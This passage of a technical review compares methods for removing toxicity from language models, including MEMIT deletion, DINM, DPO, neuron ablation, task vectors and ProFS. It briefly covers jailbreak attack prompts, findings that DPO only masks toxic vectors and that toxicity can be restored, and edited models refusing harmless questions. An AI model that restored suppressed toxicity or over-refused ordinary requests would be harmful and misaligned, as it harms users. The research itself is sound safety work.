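"Deletion" is not quite accurate, because the search never identifies the value vector that the model had stored. It finds a change that makes the toxic token unlikely, and MEMIT then adds that change to the weights. The change may counteract toxic content from elsewhere in the network instead of cancelling the stored vector.

### What editing and deletion achieved

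Before any edit, 62.86% of GPT-2 XL's continuations were toxic, and its perplexity on these prompts was 78.2. The table gives the results for each choice of layers. "Early" layers are a random selection from the first 15, and the single-layer figures for random and early layers are averages.

| Layers edited | Toxic (%), harmless word as target | Perplexity | Toxic (%), canned refusal as target | Perplexity |
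|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random layer | 58.2 | 90.3 | 47.5 | 88.1 |
| Several random layers | 45.8 | 129.0 | 28.6 | 106.1 |
| One early layer | 58.1 | 90.2 | 54.1 | 91.9 |
| Several early layers | 57.7 | 133.0 | 37.4 | 133.0 |
| One traced layer | 59.2 | 86.3 | 56.2 | 88.6 |
| Several traced layers | 57.4 | 98.9 | 53.4 | 105.6 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in toxicity from 62.86% to 28.61%, comes from editing random layers. Editing the layers identified by tracing lowered toxicity only to 53.42%, at almost the same perplexity. This fits poorly with the idea that toxic memories have a specific location and should be edited there.

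Perplexity doesn't capture all of the damage, though. After edits to random layers, the model repeated "provocative prompts", a phrase from the canned refusal, over and over in one sample continuation. Text like this gets a low toxicity score but is useless. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of the output on a random sample of about 100 prompts, with ten continuations each. They also used this sample to compare editing with deletion.

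| Operation and layers | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit early layers | 27.25 | 133.0 | 3.19 |
| Edit traced layers | 31.27 | 105.6 | 3.29 |
| Delete in early layers | 19.41 | 125.9 | 3.69 |
| Delete in traced layers | 22.25 | 102.4 | 3.82 |

Deletion is better than editing on all three measures, for both choices of layers. Editing several random layers gave even less toxic text on this sample (18.12%), but its coherence score was only 2.73. Deletion in traced layers therefore looks like the best compromise. It gives lower perplexity and slightly higher coherence than deletion in early layers, while the difference in toxicity is small enough to be due to chance.

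Readers can't calculate from this table how much toxicity deletion removed, because Das and colleagues give no figures for the unedited model on the sample. The unedited model's 62.86% on the full set can't be used instead, because the same edit to traced layers gave 53.42% toxic output on the full set and 31.27% on the sample. The sample must have been easier, or the team must have measured it differently. The perplexities of the two edits are identical to those for the full set.

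A more serious limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that they tested only the prompts they had edited. An edit might have no effect on a rephrased prompt, or on a new one that triggers the same insult. The standard test for edits to facts is to count how often they work on paraphrases. Without a similar test here, we can't tell whether the team removed a toxic association or made about 1,300 separate patches.

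### Does it matter where a memory is?

Hase and colleagues had already found that tracing is a poor guide to editing, even for facts. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing the usual layers changed those facts anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

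The team also found that the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the others for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact by minimising the probability of the right answer, which is essentially what Das and colleagues later did with toxic tokens. In these tests, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for measures based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

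The likely explanation is that tracing shows which states carry information while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change in the weights would most effectively alter the answer. Because each layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer can override information retrieved in another. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. If this is also true of toxic associations, successfully editing a layer doesn't show that the association was stored there.

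Tracing still has some value. It drew attention to MLP layers and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. It may also help preserve text quality, as Das and colleagues argue. Coherence was 3.29 when they edited traced layers and 2.73 when they edited several random ones.

But most of this gain seems to come from avoiding the later layers, since random choices among the first 15 layers scored 3.19. The remaining gain is only 0.10. The evidence for tracing is stronger on perplexity, which was 105.6 for traced layers and 133 for random early ones. But the traced edits also removed less toxicity, and a weaker edit would probably do less damage anyway. A fair comparison needs edits that reduce toxicity equally. The team came closer to this by varying the KL penalty from 0 to 0.09 and plotting toxicity against perplexity. Deletion gave a better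 trade-off than editing in traced layers, but a worse one in random early layers. Tracing may therefore help with deletion in particular, although Hase and colleagues' results for erasing facts are a reason to want more evidence than one small model can provide.

### DINM: editing a layer with one example

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted chat models to refuse dangerous requests even when a user puts them inside an attack prompt, such as a role-playing scenario designed to get around safety training. They ruled out ROME and MEMIT because these methods need an explicit subject, which a long attack prompt doesn't have.

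Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts. Each item includes a safe answer, an unsafe answer, and four kinds of further input for testing whether an edit generalises: the harmful question without the attack, the same question with another attack, another question with the same attack, and another question with another attack. This is a more demanding test of generalisation than Das and colleagues attempted. To judge whether a response is safe, the team trained a classifier on 1,800 labelled answers, and its accuracy is about 97%.

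The team's editing method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), first selects a layer. It runs the model on the safe answer and the unsafe answer and picks the layer where the resulting states are furthest apart:

ℓ_toxic = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat each have 32 layers. In Mistral, the layer identified as toxic was the last one for all 1,350 test items. In Llama, it was layer 29 for 1,147 items and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. These "toxic" layers are at the end of the network, while Das and colleagues found them at the beginning. The two teams studied different harms in different models, but their measures also favour different layers. The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer, so the representations of two different texts tend to move further apart as they pass through the network. A rule that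 chooses the layer with the largest raw distance will probably choose a late one, whether or not it contains anything toxic.

DINM then freezes everything except the second weight matrix of the chosen MLP layer and trains that matrix for ten steps on a single example. The loss is

L = 0.1 × [−log P(safe answer | attack prompt)] + KL(P after ‖ P before) on an ordinary question

The first term makes the safe answer more likely, and the second discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary requests. DINM also appends a fixed instruction to every user's query, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

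DINM raised the average share of safe responses across the four generalisation tests from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama 2 and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral. It also outperformed DPO on a separate test set, although DPO had trained on thousands of examples. For Mistral, DINM averaged 97.1% and DPO 93.7%. For Llama 2, DPO scored 84.2%, and the paper gives DINM's score as 92.2% in one place and 88.2% in another.

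These results are impressive for ten training steps, but much of the improvement comes from the added instruction. The next table shows the average over the same four tests when Wang and colleagues left out parts of the method.

| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat, safe (%) | Mistral 7B, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Instruction only, no tuning | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Tuning only, no instruction | 77.7 | 75.7 |
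| Instruction and tuning of a random layer | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| Full DINM | 86.7 | 96.8 |

The instruction alone provides half of the total gain in Llama 2 and slightly more than half in Mistral. The comparison between DPO and DINM includes this instruction, so it does not isolate the effect of the edit.

Wang and colleagues take the difference between the last two rows as evidence that locating the toxic region matters. The choice of layer does make a large difference. The random layer for Mistral was layer 1, and tuning it gave worse results than the instruction alone. Tuning layer 15 or layer 31 gave 75.7% and 78.1%, hardly better than the instruction alone, while layer 32 gave 96.8%. But always tuning Mistral's last layer would have meant editing the same layer as DINM for every test item, without comparing any safe and unsafe answers. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding for facts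 that some layers are better to edit than others, but locating the individual memory adds little or nothing.

### Why DINM is close to fine-tuning

DINM's training term is the standard loss of supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a desired answer. DINM differs in using one example and changing one matrix. Wang and colleagues' baselines include fine-tuning a single layer chosen by causal tracing, which averages 68.1% on the four tests in Llama 2 and 54.3% in Mistral. (The paper's own averages for this baseline are higher because they also count success on the edited input.) DINM without its instruction scores higher, at 77.7% and 75.7%, but it is a similar kind of fine-tuning at another layer with other settings.

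The mathematics of a training step makes the boundary between editing and fine-tuning even less clear. Suppose the matrix W receives the activation pattern kₜ at position t of a text and returns Wkₜ. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

W′ = W − η (g₁k₁ᵀ + g₂k₂ᵀ + … + gₜkₜᵀ)

Each term is an outer product of a value and a key, as in Kohonen's memory, so fine-tuning also writes memories, one for every position in the text. ROME writes a single key-value pair and uses C⁻¹ to protect the others, so we know which key the edit is for. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the distinctive change ROME makes to the weights to identify the edited layer. DINM writes many overlapping pairs over ten steps and relies on the KL term to limit the damage. Someone using DINM can't tell from the weight change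 which toxic association it has removed, and it may not have removed any.

The way DINM generalises also suggests that it teaches the model to refuse. After an edit based on an example from one category, Mistral responded safely to more than 95% of previously successful attacks from the other eight categories. Llama 2 did so for more than 70%. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harmful request activate the same toxic region. This is possible, but if toxic associations were separate memories, removing one about offensive language should not stop a model from giving advice on financial crime. A general tendency to refuse would explain the results more simply.

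It would also explain the side effects. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually apologised and declined to give an opinion. Mistral's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and its score for summarising articles fell from 16.4 to 13.0. Llama 2's losses were smaller, from 55.2% to 53.4% on general knowledge and from 22.3 to 20.2 on summarising. Both models also tended to repeat the same sentence several times when they refused.

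The team nevertheless argues that DINM partly erases toxicity, while DPO only avoids it. Following earlier work on toxic vectors, they trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments from Mistral's internal states, then applied it to the weights in the edited region. DPO and supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the toxicity of these weights but did change the activations entering them. DINM reduced the toxicity of the weights by 2.72% and left the activations unchanged.

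The unchanged activations are not evidence for erasure, because DINM changes only the matrix that receives them and so cannot affect them for a given text. The reduction of 2.72% is evidence, but it is very small compared with the rise in safe responses from 47.3% to 96.8%. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism hypothetical and say that DINM reduces toxicity only to a certain extent. If the probe measures toxicity correctly, nearly all of the toxic content it detects is still in the edited matrix.

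## What safety fine-tuning does to toxic associations

DINM seems to work mostly by teaching a model to refuse. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also teaches refusal, using thousands of examples. It has become a core component of modern language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for safety.

The case for training is mostly practical. Developers don't need to know where in the network an insult comes from, so they don't have to rely on causal tracing, which is a poor guide to editing. Training can also address harms that no list of toxic words would catch, such as polite instructions for committing fraud.

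Much of the case against using safety fine-tuning to erase toxic associations comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* compared two models before and after DPO and found that the weights that promote toxic words were still there.

### How to find toxic vectors

The two models were GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, and Llama 2 7B. For each model, the team first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as its input. They ran the model on comments from a public collection and averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the positions in a comment, which gives a vector x̄. Leaving out constant terms, the probe estimates

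P(toxic | x̄) = σ(w · x̄)

where σ is the logistic function and w is the vector that training adjusts. The collection contains 561,808 comments with labels for toxicity. On the tenth of them that the team held back for testing, the probe was right 94% of the time, so w is a direction in the stream that goes with toxic text.

MLP neurons add their value vectors to the same stream, so one can measure how closely each value vector points along w. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 value vectors in all. Lee and colleagues ranked these by cosine similarity with w and took the top 128 as toxic vectors. (Other cut-offs gave similar results.)

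Projecting the toxic vectors onto the vocabulary shows which words they promote. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The vector closest to w, in layer 19, promotes mostly swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote sexual terms. These vectors look a lot like the discrete, readable items that advocates of removal hope to find.

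To check that the vectors matter, the team subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's stream while the model continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. They chose the multiple to give about the same perplexity as DPO. They also measured F1, which rises as the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences overlap more with the real continuations.

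| Intervention | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity | Llama 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.1 | 0.227 |
| Subtract the probe's direction w | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.256 | 6.5 | 0.225 |
| Subtract one toxic vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.171 | 6.5 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.138 | 6.6 | 0.194 |

Subtracting a single toxic vector achieves 60% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and 85% in Llama 2. Like Pettyjohn's memories, the subtraction pushes every prompt away from a toxic direction, regardless of which neurons wrote in that direction, so it differs from deleting the vector from the weights. The result shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the neuron is the source of the toxicity.

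### What DPO leaves in place

For DPO, Lee and colleagues needed pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and GPT-2's own most likely continuation as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, they used the probe to steer GPT-2 toward toxic text. They made 24,576 pairs, although GPT-2 stopped improving after about 6,700.

Toxicity fell by more than half in both models. None of the training prompts was provocative, so what the models learned carried over to very different prompts. This favours training, since Das and colleagues tested their edits only on the prompts they had edited.

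The team then compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. Every parameter vector in both models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. A vector could still change by about 14% of its length at that similarity, but the average norm difference was below 0.00001, so the toxic vectors had not changed meaningfully.

Their activations had changed, though. On the provocative prompts, the neurons with the most toxic value vectors fired much less than before. If training shifts the stream x by an offset δ, the activation of a neuron with key k changes from f(x · k) to

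f((x + δ) · k) = f(x · k + δ · k)

Suppose x · k is 0.5 for a provocative prompt and δ · k is −0.7. GPT-2's activation function f is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that returns small negative numbers for moderately negative inputs. The activation falls from f(0.5) = 0.35 to f(0.5 − 0.7) = −0.08. The neuron used to add its toxic value vector to the stream and now subtracts a little of it. Its key and value are the same as before; in associative-memory terms, DPO has changed the query.

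In GPT-2, the offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to δ, but their changes still push the residual stream along δ. This happens because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of the change. Each contribution is tiny, but they add up across the nearly 78,000 neurons before layer 19.

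Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They contrast this with earlier experiments where fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, without this penalty, produced local "wrappers" in late layers.

In Llama 2, the MLP layers multiply each neuron's usual activation, which acts as a gate, by a second number that also depends on the residual stream. After DPO, both numbers were lower for the toxic vectors, but the earlier value vectors didn't show the pattern found in GPT-2. The gate's weights also barely changed, and the paper doesn't trace what lowers the gate's value. "Bypassing" toxic vectors therefore describes both models, but Lee and colleagues explain how it happens only in GPT-2.

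By adjusting a few internal components, the team restored all of GPT-2's original toxicity and about half of what Llama 2 had lost. They concluded that DPO bypasses toxic capabilities without removing them, and asked whether a better method could eliminate the toxic regions.

### Deleting and patching toxic neurons

The adjustment restored toxicity, which shows that the toxic vectors can still produce it. But it also made them far more influential than they were before training, so the result doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, raised a broader form of this doubt and tested it on four models.

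*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), the first posted version of this work, covers only GPT-2 Medium but includes the most direct test of deletion. The team set the activations of toxic neurons to zero, which has the same effect on the output as deleting their value vectors from the weights.

| Neurons switched off in GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
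| 100 most toxic | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| 1,000 most toxic | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| 200 most toxic with positive activations | 0.366 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 most toxic with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| 2,000 most toxic with positive activations | 0.319 | 29.1 |
| None, but after DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Switching off 1,000 toxic neurons works less well than switching off 100. Many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations, so they subtract toxic content from the residual stream, and switching them off leaves that content in. Sparing these neurons works better. Switching off 200 toxic neurons with positive activations, 0.2% of all neurons, achieves 36% of DPO's reduction in toxicity with almost no increase in perplexity. Switching off more brings the reduction to about 55% of DPO's, where it levels off, but by then perplexity is much higher than after DPO.

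The 2025 paper asks a slightly different question, namely how much of DPO's effect passes through the toxic neurons. To answer it, Yang and colleagues took each original model and set the activations of its toxic neurons to the average values they have after DPO. This is called activation patching. They then compared the fall in toxicity with the fall that DPO itself produces. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, patching 256 neurons lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. (The scores differ from those above because the team had switched to another classifier.) The neurons' share is

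(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 24%

They did this for the 256 neurons closest to each model's probe direction and for a smaller group whose top ten tokens include at least one that GPT-4o classified as toxic.

| Model | Neurons with readable toxic tokens | Their share of DPO's effect | Share of the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
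| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The bypass account of DPO is therefore incomplete for GPT-2 and explains very little in Llama 3.1 and Gemma. Part of the difference could be that 256 neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger model. Size can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of MLP neurons, yet the 256 neurons account for quite different shares of DPO's effect in each. The neurons that a person could recognise as toxic account for even less. Gemma has only three value vectors with toxic words, and quieting them as DPO does would have almost no effect.

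### Many small shifts

To find the rest of the effect, the team calculated what each neuron contributes along the probe's direction. These contributions add up to the layer's output, so their changes add up to the change in the output. If neuron i has activation mᵢ and value vector vᵢ before DPO, and mᵢ′ and vᵢ′ afterwards, the reduction it contributes is

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · w / ‖w‖

The value vectors hardly change, so this is very nearly (mᵢ − mᵢ′)aᵢ, where aᵢ measures how far vᵢ points along w. A neuron whose value vector points toward toxicity (aᵢ > 0) therefore reduces toxicity when its activation falls, and one whose vector points away from toxicity (aᵢ < 0) does so when its activation rises.

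A strongly toxic neuron with aᵢ = 0.5 whose activation falls from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes a reduction of 0.1. A weakly anti-toxic neuron with aᵢ = −0.02 whose activation rises from −0.10 to −0.05 contributes a reduction of only 0.001. A hundred such weak neurons together contribute the same reduction as the toxic one, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

After DPO, 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less toxicity than before, and the rest contributed more. In GPT-2 Medium, the reductions added up to 48.0, but increases from other neurons cancelled 85% of that, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The toxicity of a neuron's value vector had almost no correlation with how much its activation shifted (0.001 to 0.004 across the four models), so DPO does not appear to single out toxic neurons. But over so many neurons, a very slight bias toward reducing toxicity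 can still add up to a clear fall.

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether each neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The toxic neurons in Lee and colleagues' explanation belong to the group whose value vectors point toward toxicity and whose activations were positive. The next table shows toxicity scores as Yang and colleagues patched one group after another.

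| Groups patched to their values after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also anti-toxic, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also toxic, negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
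| None, but after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups leaves toxicity lower than DPO does in two models and slightly higher in the other two. The patch can outperform DPO because it leaves out every neuron that DPO made more toxic. When the team patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models. This is good evidence that the decomposition identifies real effects and not just movement along an arbitrary direction.

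The exact shares are less reliable. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues attributed 31.8% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium to toxic neurons with lower positive activations. That percentage is of the total reduction before cancellation, 48.0, so these neurons account for about 15.3, twice the net reduction. One could equally say that they explain the whole effect and everything else cancels out. A workshop version of the same work, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), gives the share as 4.9%.

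Patching avoids this problem, but it replaces activations that vary with context by fixed averages, and the effects of different groups of neurons aren't additive. In Mistral, patching the roughly 70,000 neurons in the toxic, positive group lowered the score by 0.005, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it by 0.052. The conclusion that the effect is spread widely holds under all these methods, but the percentages depend on the method.

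### What each side can claim

Advocates of removal conclude from these experiments that training hides a toxic association but leaves it stored. This is right in a narrow sense, because the toxic value vectors remain nearly unchanged in the weights after DPO and can still produce toxic text. Yang and colleagues agree that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities. They suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring these capabilities back, and that this weakness may be a tradeoff for preserving the model's language. Neither team tested whether a disruption anywhere would be enough, since Lee and colleagues brought toxicity back by acting on the toxic vectors themselves.

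The results also may not carry over to other kinds of safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that studies of model internals often suggest that current safety behaviour is shallow and localized, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusal mainly to MLP layers and to blocks in the middle of the network. Refusal may well be more concentrated than a general shift away from toxic words. Unlike DPO, some training methods are also designed to erase associations.

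Toxic vectors survive fine-tuning, but deleting them from GPT-2 Medium leaves most of the toxicity in place, possibly because many other neurons contribute to it or because the model can rebuild toxic content from non-toxic vectors. The experiments also provide little evidence about toxic associations, because both teams measured how toxic the output was overall, along a single direction per model. Neither checked whether, say, a particular nationality still made "lazy" more likely after DPO.

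Advocates of training reply that a spread-out adjustment does what deleting a few neurons cannot. The deletion experiment supports this for GPT-2 Medium. The evidence for the three larger models is indirect, because patching a neuron to its value after DPO is usually a much milder change than deleting it. The low shares in Llama 3.1 and Gemma show that DPO doesn't rely on toxic neurons, but neither team tested how much deleting those neurons would achieve.

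The further claim that training does little harm to language quality is weaker than it looks. It holds for GPT-2 Medium, where perplexity rose by about 7% and F1 stayed the same. But Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes increases look small. On the ordinary scale, perplexity rose from 5.8 to 7.5 in Mistral, from about 100 to 172 in Gemma, and from 7.0 to 14.7 in Llama 3.1. F1 barely changed in these models, so the damage may be less serious than the perplexities suggest. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, perplexity rose only slightly but F1 fell by 15%. The training pairs may partly explain the damage. Yang and colleagues appear to have reused the pairs that Lee and colleagues generated with GPT-2. If so, the larger models were trained to prefer a much weaker model's writing.

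Some researchers prefer to filter harmful content out of the original training data so that models never learn it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on text about biological threats. Filtering avoids the question of what fine-tuning leaves behind, but it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained, and insults are probably harder to filter out of ordinary writing than specialised biology is.

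A spread-out adjustment may not require training, either. Yang and colleagues used the signs of aᵢ and mᵢ to choose a direction of change for each neuron, then changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% while the model was running. Whatever the signs, this lowers a neuron's contribution to toxicity by 1% of |mᵢaᵢ|. Toxicity matched DPO's in Llama 3.1 and was lower than DPO's in the other three models, with little or no increase in perplexity, though F1 fell by 5% to 13%. The method needs no preference pairs, and a version that replaced the probe with the average difference between five toxic and five friendly words did nearly as well. But the method leaves every toxic vector unchanged, so, like DPO, it suppresses toxicity without erasing it.

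## Toxicity as directions spread over many weights

DPO lowers toxicity through small shifts in many neurons, and deleting the neurons that look toxic leaves most of the toxicity in place. Some researchers conclude that edits should remove a direction instead of a set of individual neurons. This can be a direction in the residual stream, to which thousands of value vectors each contribute a little, or a direction in the space of all the model's weights.

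### Subtracting a toxic copy

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, find such a direction without looking inside the network. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text and subtract the original weights θ from the weights of the copy. They call the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_toxic − θ

Adding τ to the original weights produces the toxic copy. Subtracting a multiple of it moves the model the opposite way:

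θ_new = θ − λτ

The method strengthens toxic associations in a copy of the model to weaken them in the original. The editor picks λ by testing the model on held-out data.

The team tried this on GPT-2 Large, using public comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 to make the toxic copy. They then scored 1,000 texts from each version of the model with Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
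|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 57 | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless comments | 1.8 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtraction reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 in 1,000 and raised perplexity by only 3%. The random vector had no effect, so the reduction depends on the direction of the change, not its size. But this was a fairly easy case, because the original model was rarely toxic in this test. GPT-2 models produce toxic text for more than half of the provocative prompts that other teams use.

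Training the model to predict toxic comments badly (gradient ascent) destroyed it, although this also reverses what training on toxic text would do. The difference is probably in how far the weights move. Ordinary training takes smaller steps as the model learns to predict the text, so τ stays fairly short. Gradient ascent has no such limit, which is also why Das and colleagues' deletion objective needed a penalty.

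In a linear associative memory, subtracting the task vector weakens each association in proportion to how much fine-tuning strengthened it. Suppose the original model holds two toxic associations, each with strength 1, and fine-tuning raises the first to 3 and the second to 1.5. The task vector contains the increases, 2 and 0.5. With λ = 0.5, subtraction reduces the first association to 0 but leaves the second at 0.75. With λ = 2, it removes the second but takes the first to −3, so the model avoids the word in that context. No single λ removes both. An association that fine-tuning on the toxic comments didn't change would keep its full strength.

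Toxic comments also teach a model the style and subjects of online comments, so a toxic task vector contains more than toxicity. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) report in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* that subtracting the whole vector lowers a language model's performance on general knowledge and reasoning. They therefore compare it with task vectors for other tasks. At each layer, they find the directions in which each task vector changes the layer's output and build a matrix that projects onto those directions. They then multiply the matrices for the different tasks. The product leaves directions that all the tasks share nearly unchanged and shrinks directions that belong to only one task.

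For two tasks, the factor by which a direction shrinks is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of directions. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if this factor is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. They remove the shared part from the toxic task vector and subtract only the remainder. They report that this reduced toxicity by 47% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hate speech about minority groups, without harming general knowledge. This separation works only if each task vector occupies just part of the available space. A full-rank change to a square weight matrix affects every direction, so the method would classify all of it as shared.

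### ProFS: a subspace from pairs of sentences

A task vector has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, instead look for toxic directions in the residual stream, which has only 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 Medium. Their method is ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which they first called DeTox.

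It starts from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one harmless. Uppaal and colleagues assume that a sentence's embedding, the vector that represents it at a given layer, is a sum of several parts. For a toxic embedding x⁺ and a harmless one x⁻,

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

Here μ is a direction that goes with frequent words such as "the", and a⁺ and a⁻ are numbers. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f gives the amount of each. Cg is the context that the two sentences share, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels the context:

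x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻)

The editor puts these differences into a matrix T₀, with one row for each pair. The next step, centring, removes the frequent-word part from every row. ProFS estimates μ as the average of the harmless embeddings and calculates

T = T₀ (I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

What remains is toxic content plus noise. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the rows' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The editor keeps the first k directions, v₁ to vₖ, as the toxic subspace. The matrix

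P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ

projects any vector onto this subspace. Finally, ProFS replaces the second weight matrix W of the MLP layer with

W′ = (I − P) W

The columns of W are the layer's value vectors, so each one loses its toxic part and keeps the rest. The layer can no longer write anything in the toxic subspace, whichever neurons fire. A typical value vector loses very little. If it points in a random direction, removing 2 of 1,024 dimensions takes away about 0.2% of its squared length.

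Projection also removes differences between contexts, which Pettyjohn's subtraction of a constant vector does not. If an MLP layer adds 3 units along the toxic direction after the name of a nationality and 1 unit after a neutral phrase, projection leaves 0 in both cases. Projection thus removes the layer's contribution to the toxic association, although attention heads can still write in the same direction.

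### What ProFS removes, and where

When projected onto the vocabulary, the directions in layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium fit the assumed split fairly well. The vector μ promotes "and", "the" and punctuation. The first direction after centring promotes swear words, and the second adds "damn", "stupid" and "kinda". The third promotes "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth promotes "nation" and "globalization". The team therefore removed two directions from GPT-2 Medium.

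The presence of "kinda" suggests that the method may also remove informal language. The harmless sentences come from Wikipedia, so they differ from the toxic ones in style as well as in toxicity.

For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues removed ten directions. They estimated this number statistically and then tuned it, and they warn that such methods are highly sensitive to the choice of directions. Without centring, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score fell to 0.099, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it produced nonsense, because the edit had removed the direction for common words.

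The choice of layers also has a large effect.

| Layers of GPT-2 Medium edited | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 29.7 |
| 1–24 | 0.498 | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 0.746 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 0.448 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 0.320 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 0.268 | 32.5 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic. The directions that separate toxic from harmless sentences in those layers evidently do something other than produce toxic text. This is evidence against Das and colleagues' suggestion that early layers store toxic memories.

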